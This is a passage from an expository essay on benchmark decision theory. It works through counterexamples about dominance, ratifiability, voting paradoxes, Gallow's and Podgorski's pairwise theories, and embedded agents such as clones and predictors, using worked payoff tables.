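(Down, Right) is again an equilibrium, and it now gives each player 10. The ban again forbids it, because Up weakly dominates Down and Left weakly dominates Right. Two players who obey the ban get 1 each.

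I don't think this shows that the ban is wrong. If Row has even a slight doubt that Column will play Right, and her choice is no evidence about his, she should also play Up according to CDT and EDT. The ban only makes a difference when she is completely certain that he will play Right. Two-boxers are also used to the idea that rational players can do worse together than irrational ones.

Game theorists are not united against the ban, either. Dekel and Fudenberg (1990) note that some theorists had proposed the repeated deletion of weakly dominated strategies as a requirement of rational play. They argue that once players have doubts about each other's payoffs, rationality justifies only one round of this, followed by repeated deletion of strictly dominated strategies. Wedgwood needs only the one round. Stopping there also avoids a complication described in the lecture notes, since the strategies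 left after repeated deletion of weakly dominated ones can depend on the order of deletion. The ban therefore conflicts with the view that any equilibrium strategy is rationally permissible, but not with game theory in general.

A more serious difficulty concerns what the players believe. Dekel, Friedenberg and Siniscalchi (2016), in *Lexicographic beliefs and assumption*, point out that avoiding weakly dominated strategies requires you to treat everything your opponent might do as possible, whereas reasoning that your opponent is rational requires you to rule some of it out. Wedgwood's defense has the same problem, because it assumes that no state has zero probability. If the states are other people's choices and you know that those people follow BT, some states will have zero probability.

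Bassett thinks the problem extends beyond a single rule, and warns of "a long shadow over the prospects of unifying decision theory and game theory". That seems too strong for a conflict that arises only when a player is completely certain what the other will do.

### Counterexamples without dominated options

In the final section of his paper, Bassett constructs a counterexample to BT. The full article is paywalled, and the openly available notes don't include the payoffs or probabilities. The notes describe only a dispute about ratifiability among three acts, A, B and C, of which only A is ratifiable.

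Schwarz's last example raises the same issue, and its numbers are public. It again involves two buttons and a twin who will almost certainly do what you do:

| | Twin presses red | Twin presses green | Twin presses neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press red | $10 | $0 | $10 |
| Press green | $5 | $5 | −$40 |
| Press neither | $0 | $10 | $0 |
| Benchmark | $5 | $5 | −$10 |

No option dominates another, so the ban doesn't apply. Pressing red has an ECV of +5, pressing green has 0, and pressing neither has +10. BT therefore recommends pressing neither, which will almost certainly get you nothing, even though pressing red would almost certainly get you $10.

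Red is also the only ratifiable option. If you assume that you press red, you expect $10, and switching would get you less. If you assume that you press green, pressing neither looks better. If you assume that you press neither, pressing red looks better. EDT recommends red, and so do the versions of CDT that Schwarz considers sensible.

A reviewer suggested to Bassett that Wedgwood could treat ratifiability as one consideration among several, not a requirement. On this view, A's ratifiability helps to explain why you may choose A, but doesn't rule out choosing B or C. Bassett answers that we would still need to know why B and C are permissible if choosing them means using one's powers badly. He allows that Wedgwood might say other considerations in their favor are strong enough.

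In Schwarz's example, it's hard to see what those considerations could be. Wedgwood didn't require ratifiability because sometimes no option is ratifiable, but here exactly one is. Pressing neither button scores well only because green would cost you $40 if your twin pressed neither, which lowers the benchmark in that column to −$10. That is a reason to prefer pressing neither to pressing green, but not to pressing red, which pays $10 more than pressing neither in the same column.

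A better reply would be to use Wedgwood's other procedure, which eliminates options in rounds. Neither he nor Schwarz applies it to this case, but it gives the right answer if every candidate benchmark must average at least two options and use the same options in every column. Green is not best on any of these benchmarks, so the procedure eliminates it in the first round. Red then beats the "neither" option by +5 to −5.

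Unfortunately, the same procedure fails in a similar case that Schwarz gives just before this one:

| | Twin presses red | Twin presses green | Twin presses neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press red | $10 | $0 | $10 |
| Press green | $0 | $10 | −$40 |
| Press neither | $5 | $5 | $0 |

The simple average again recommends pressing neither button, which scores +10 against +5 for each button. This time, the procedure removes red in the first round because red is not best on any candidate benchmark. That leaves green, with an ECV of +2.5, and pressing neither, with an ECV of +20. The procedure therefore recommends pressing neither, which gets you nothing, although both buttons are ratifiable and either one would almost certainly pay you $10.

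## Later theories, and agents that can be predicted or copied

Later writers have mostly kept BT's rule for two options while rejecting its way of handling three or more. David Barnett reached the same two-option rule in an unpublished manuscript, "Graded Ratifiability". He compares how much better A would be than B, assuming you choose A, with how much better B would be than A, assuming you choose B. On his rule, you should prefer the act with the higher figure. Gallow notes that this matches Wedgwood's rule when the benchmark is an average, because each act's ECV is then half of Barnett's figure for it.

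Abelard Podgorski defends the same rule in *Tournament Decision Theory* and cites Bassett for a case that tests it. You may take one of two boxes, and a predictor has already guessed which one you will take. If she predicted A, she put $10,000 in Box A. If she predicted B, she put $1,000 in Box B and paid $1,000,000 into your bank account.

| | A predicted | B predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Take A | $10,000 | $1,000,000 |
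| Take B | $0 | $1,001,000 |

If she is infallible, A has an ECV of +5,000 and B has an ECV of +500, so BT requires A. EDT requires B because of the million. CDT recommends A unless you are more than about 91% confident that she predicted B. Podgorski reports that Bassett discusses a case with this structure and finds both choices intuitively rational. Podgorski doesn't say whether that case is the counterexample in Bassett's final section.

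Both acts are ratifiable here, so whichever you choose, you will be glad you didn't choose the other. For anyone who shares Bassett's intuition, Podgorski suggests amending BT to permit both acts when both are ratifiable, and to compare margins only when neither is. Wedgwood could adopt this without changing BT's verdict on Newcomb's problem or the Psychopath Button. The amendment would not help with three or more options, where most of BT's problems arise.

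### Options as voters

Briggs explains why those problems are hard to avoid. *Decision-Theoretic Paradoxes as Voting Paradoxes* treats the options as both candidates and voters. Each option's vote is the ranking you would give all the options if you assumed you had chosen that one. In Newcomb's problem, both votes rank two-boxing first, because taking both boxes looks $1,000 better whichever choice you assume you have made.

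Briggs proves that no theory that scores options can satisfy both of two conditions, which Podgorski restates. The first, a Pareto condition, is that A must rank above B if no voter prefers B to A and at least one prefers A to B. The second, a kind of self-sovereignty, is that the ranking of A and B may depend only on the votes of A and B.

Three options are enough to show the conflict. Suppose the votes are as follows:

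| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | A | B |
| B | A | B | C |
| C | B | C | A |

Voters A and B both prefer A to B. By the second condition, C's vote cannot affect that comparison, so we can suppose that C agrees. The Pareto condition then puts A above B. The same reasoning puts B above C and C above A, but no set of scores can fit all three rankings.

Every theory of this kind must therefore violate at least one condition. EDT violates the Pareto condition in Newcomb's problem, where it recommends one-boxing even though both voters prefer two-boxing. CDT violates the second condition because it weights votes by how likely you think you are to choose each option.

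Without its ban on dominated acts, BT violates the Pareto condition. In Schwarz's first case with a twin, all three voters prefer pressing neither button to pressing green, but BT ranks green first. The ban fixes this but makes BT violate the second condition. Suppose green paid $65 instead of $55 when your twin presses red. "Neither" would no longer dominate green, so the ban would not apply, and green would rank above "neither" with a score of −30 against −40. Only the red voter's opinion would have changed, but the ranking of green and "neither" would be reversed.

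A benchmark theorist can reply that the Pareto condition has no rationale here. Agreement among voters in an election matters because they have interests of their own. The "voters" here are only the sets of beliefs you would have after making different choices, and if an act should be judged on the assumption that you choose it, the other sets are irrelevant. But this reply would equally justify choosing green. To exclude green, Wedgwood needs some reason to care that another act is better from every point of view, and such a reason is close to the Pareto condition he would be rejecting.

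### Keeping the strongest preferences

Gallow starts by comparing acts in pairs instead of scoring them. For each pair, A and B, he subtracts Barnett's figure for B from Barnett's figure for A, which gives twice the difference between their ECVs in a two-way choice. You have reason to prefer A if the result is positive and B if it is negative, and the reason is stronger the further the result is from zero. Barnett stops there, and so accepts that your preferences may form a cycle. Gallow thinks cyclic preferences are irrational, so he lists the preferences from strongest to weakest and works down the list, striking out any that would complete a cycle with those he has already kept. The method comes from a voting rule devised by Nicolaus Tideman.

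His example is the Improvement Cycle. You must take one of three boxes, P, Q or R. If the predictor expected P, she put $50 in R. If she expected Q, she put $150 in P, and if she expected R, she put $100 in Q. She is right 80% of the time, and her errors are evenly split between the other two boxes. This gives the following expected contents:

| | If you choose P | If you choose Q | If you choose R |
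|---|---|---|---|
| Box P | $15 | $120 | $15 |
| Box Q | $10 | $10 | $80 |
| Box R | $40 | $5 | $5 |

P is worth $5 more than Q if you choose P, and Q is worth $110 less than P if you choose Q, so the preference for P over Q has a strength of 5 − (−110) = 115. The preference for Q over R has a strength of 80, and the preference for R over P has a strength of 15. These preferences form a cycle, so Gallow drops the weakest, R over P, and ranks the boxes P, Q, R.

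With an averaging benchmark, BT ranks the boxes P, R, Q, with ECVs of about −6.7, −28.3 and −35. The ban makes no difference, since no box dominates another. Both theories recommend P, but BT's ranking reverses two of the three pairwise preferences, including the one with a strength of 80. Gallow's theory reverses only the one with a strength of 15.

The difference matters more in Schwarz's cases. In his last one, BT recommends pressing neither button instead of red. Gallow's method gives a strength of 45 to preferring "neither" to green and 20 to preferring red to "neither", while red and green tie. Treating red and green as equal would complete a cycle, so the method drops that comparison and ranks red first. It also picks red in the other two twin cases, without needing a ban. It ignores duplicate options, so ten identical buttons are no more attractive than one.

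### When a dominated act looks rational

Gallow's method sometimes permits an act that another act strictly dominates. He accepts this because of a case from Spencer and Wells's *Why Take Both Boxes?*, usually called the Semi-Frustrator. You press a white or a black button, with either hand, and receive whatever is in the box of that color. A predictor has put $100 in the box she expected you not to choose. She is right 90% of the time about people who use their right hand, but only 50% about people who use their left. Using your right hand earns you an extra $5.

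| | $100 in the white box | $100 in the black box |
|---|---|---|
| White, right hand | $105 | $5 |
| White, left hand | $100 | $0 |
| Black, right hand | $5 | $105 |
| Black, left hand | $0 | $100 |

For either button, using your right hand pays $5 more in both states. But you expect only $15 if you use your right hand and $50 if you use your left. Spencer and Wells conclude that you should use your left hand, and that the principle forbidding strictly dominated acts is false.

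This looks like the argument for one-boxing, since left-handers end up richer. Spencer and Wells, who are two-boxers, reply that one-boxers are richer because they choose in rooms that contain more money. That can't explain why left-handers do better in the Semi-Frustrator, where everyone chooses in a room with the same amount available.

Gallow's method gives the same result. With these payoffs, there is a reason of strength 70 to prefer pressing white with your left hand to pressing black with your right, and a reason of strength only 10 to prefer your right hand for the same button. The stronger reasons override the weaker ones. Gallow writes that "Everyone's sin is no one's sin." Every option is worse than some other in a pairwise comparison, so he thinks this cannot rule any of them out.

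BT's formula also gives this answer without the ban. The benchmark is $52.50 in both states, so pressing with your left hand has an ECV of −2.5 and pressing with your right has −37.5. Adding the ban removes both left-handed options and leaves you with an expected $15. If Spencer and Wells are right, even the strict ban, which Bassett thought easier to defend, is mistaken.

Wedgwood could reject their intuition, as he rejects one-boxing, because switching hands would gain you $5 whatever the boxes contain. But the case makes it harder to treat dominance as a basic principle that needs no argument. BT needs the ban to avoid recommending green in the twin case, but here the ban costs you an expected $35.

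Ratifiability faces a similar problem. In a case by Brian Skyrms, you choose one of three shells. The first contains $1 if a predictor expected you to choose it. If she expected you to choose the second or third, that shell contains $9 and the other of those two contains $10. Only the first shell is ratifiable, because if you chose either of the others, you would know that you could get more by switching. BT, Gallow, and Spencer and Wells all reject the first shell. The observation in Bassett's notes that only one of three acts is ratifiable therefore does not by itself show that the other two are irrational.

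### Tournaments and the reception of Bassett's paper

*Tournament Decision Theory* also compares options in pairs, but counts only which option wins, not by how much. In the version Podgorski uses for illustration, the permissible options are the smallest group whose members each beat everything outside it. In the Improvement Cycle, P beats Q, Q beats R and R beats P, so you may take any box.

This softens the conflict with IIA. In Wedgwood's three-box case, adding Box C makes Box B permissible but leaves Box A permissible too, whereas BT switches from requiring A to requiring B. On Podgorski's theory, adding an option you should not choose never changes which of the others you may choose. But the theory can be too permissive. In Schwarz's first twin case, red beats "neither", "neither" beats green, and green beats red, so you may press green, although "neither" is certain to pay more than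 green. Podgorski's theory never requires a dominated act, but it allows one if the act that dominates it is also permissible.

Podgorski's objections to BT overlap with Bassett's. He calls the ban on dominated acts ad hoc, and points out that EDT would also recommend two-boxing if it excluded them first. He also thinks Wedgwood has the justification backwards. In his view, we can safely ignore absurd options because a good theory would reject them anyway, so a theory should not have to exclude them to avoid recommending them. But he credits Briggs with the point about nearly dominated options, and cites Bassett only for the two-box case.

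Gallow does not cite Bassett. Wedgwood does not appear to have published a reply, since no title on his website's list of papers, *Online Papers* (2023, updated in 2026), suggests one. Bassett's critique therefore seems to have had little direct influence, even though later theories avoid several of the problems he described.

### Choosing alongside a copy

An *embedded agent* is part of the world it reasons about, so others can predict, inspect or copy it. A computer program is the clearest example. BT applies to such agents without modification, but its verdicts depend on treating a copy's choice as a state of nature.

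Schwarz describes a suitable case in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Twinky and her clone are under arrest, and each cares only about her own sentence. If both confess, each gets five years. If both stay silent, each gets one. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years.

| | Clone confesses | Clone stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Confess | −5 | 0 |
| Stay silent | −10 | −1 |
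| Benchmark | −7.5 | −0.5 |

If the clone is certain to do whatever Twinky does, confessing has an ECV of +2.5 and staying silent has an ECV of −0.5. BT therefore recommends that Twinky confess, as CDT does, and she and her clone both serve five years. EDT recommends silence.

*Functional decision theory* (FDT), which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed, also recommends silence, but for a different reason. Under FDT, Twinky considers what would happen if her decision procedure recommended confessing, rather than what would happen if she confessed. Her clone runs the same procedure and would confess too. By the same reasoning, FDT recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem, since the predictor would have foreseen whatever the procedure recommends. Yudkowsky's earlier timeless decision theory also allowed cooperation in a one-off prisoner's dilemma.

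The disagreement is about what counts as given, and Gandalf's principle does not settle that. Someone who accepts FDT denies that an exact copy's choice is beyond your control, so they would not treat it as a state of nature. Without that choice, there is only one state, in which confessing means five years and silence means one, so BT's formula recommends silence. A benchmark theorist could therefore accept FDT's view of control and keep the formula, but would have to give up two-boxing, which BT was designed to recommend.

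Schwarz thinks FDT's advice can be "insane". If both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent and you can see the million, FDT still tells you to leave the $1,000 behind. He also points out that FDT requires you to suppose that a procedure has a different output from the one it actually has, which is mathematically impossible. He adds that Yudkowsky and Soares do not explain how to calculate probabilities on that supposition. He suggests that if we want agents that cooperate, we can build ones that care about each other. This works for agents who follow BT too. If Twinky minds her clone's years in prison as much as her own, staying silent is never worse than confessing, and it is better if the clone stays silent.

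### A seller who predicts your choice

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer devised a case called the Adversarial Offer for their 2021 paper *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*. A seller offers you two boxes at $1 each, and you may buy one or neither. She has put $3 in each box that she predicted you would not buy, and her predictions are 75% accurate.

CDT recommends buying because at least one box must be at least 50% likely to contain the $3, so buying that box seems to offer an expected profit of at least $0.50. But whichever box you buy, there is a 75% chance that the seller predicted your choice and left that box empty. Your expected result is therefore 0.75 × (−$1) + 0.25 × $2 = −$0.25.

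Oesterheld and Conitzer used the case to argue against CDT, and the following calculation for BT is not theirs. It assumes that the 75% accuracy also applies to people who buy nothing, and that the seller's errors are evenly split.

| | Box 1 predicted | Box 2 predicted | No purchase predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy Box 1 | −$1 | $2 | $2 |
| Buy Box 2 | $2 | −$1 | $2 |
| Buy nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |
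| Benchmark | $0.33 | $0.33 | $1.33 |

Buying either box has an ECV of about −0.71, and buying nothing has about −1.08, so BT recommends buying. No option dominates another, so the ban does not help. This result depends on the assumption about people who buy nothing. If the seller foresaw fewer than 37.5% of refusals, BT would recommend refusing. On the original assumptions, Gallow's and Podgorski's theories also recommend buying, because buying beats refusing in a pairwise comparison.

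Gandalf's principle explains the verdict. If you refuse, the seller probably expected you to, so both boxes probably contain $3 and you have passed up a $2 profit. If you buy, you have probably lost only $1 compared with refusing.

A causalist can reply that the loss shows that the seller has set a trap, not that the buyer is irrational. Someone could equally punish people who follow another theory. Schwarz makes this point about FDT, arguing that if someone gives FDT agents worse options than CDT agents, the FDT agents will do worse, whatever the merits of their theory.

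That reply is weaker here than in Newcomb's problem, where one-boxers are richer because the predictor left them a million. People who refuse the seller's offer get $0 whatever she predicted, so the contents of the boxes cannot explain why they do better. Every buyer could also have had $0 by refusing. The loss is also more awkward for BT than for CDT, because a causal decision theorist expects a profit under the probabilities that CDT prescribes, whereas the probabilities that BT uses for buying already imply a loss.

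BT has played little part in the debate about embedded agents, which mostly compares FDT with CDT and EDT, and Bassett's critique seems to have played none. A post on the online forum LessWrong quoted the opening of Briggs's paper, which introduces BT. But the discussion was about the voting analogy, and one reader gave up on the paper after finding no mention of timeless decision theory and no computer programs.

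*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) also concentrates on CDT and EDT. Neal argues that a predictor could be moderately accurate by using ordinary statistical patterns, and that you should then take both boxes. He thinks near-perfect accuracy would require simulating your thoughts. If the simulation is conscious, you can't tell whether you are the person or the simulation. CDT then recommends taking one box, because your choice may determine what the predictor puts in it.

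BT can follow CDT here, because you are no longer certain that you cannot affect the contents of the box. Suppose you are equally likely to be the person or the simulation, whichever act you choose, and either way you care about how much the person receives. If you are the simulation, one-boxing gains the person $1,000,000, and if you are the person, it costs you $1,000. One-boxing then has an ECV $499,500 higher than two-boxing.
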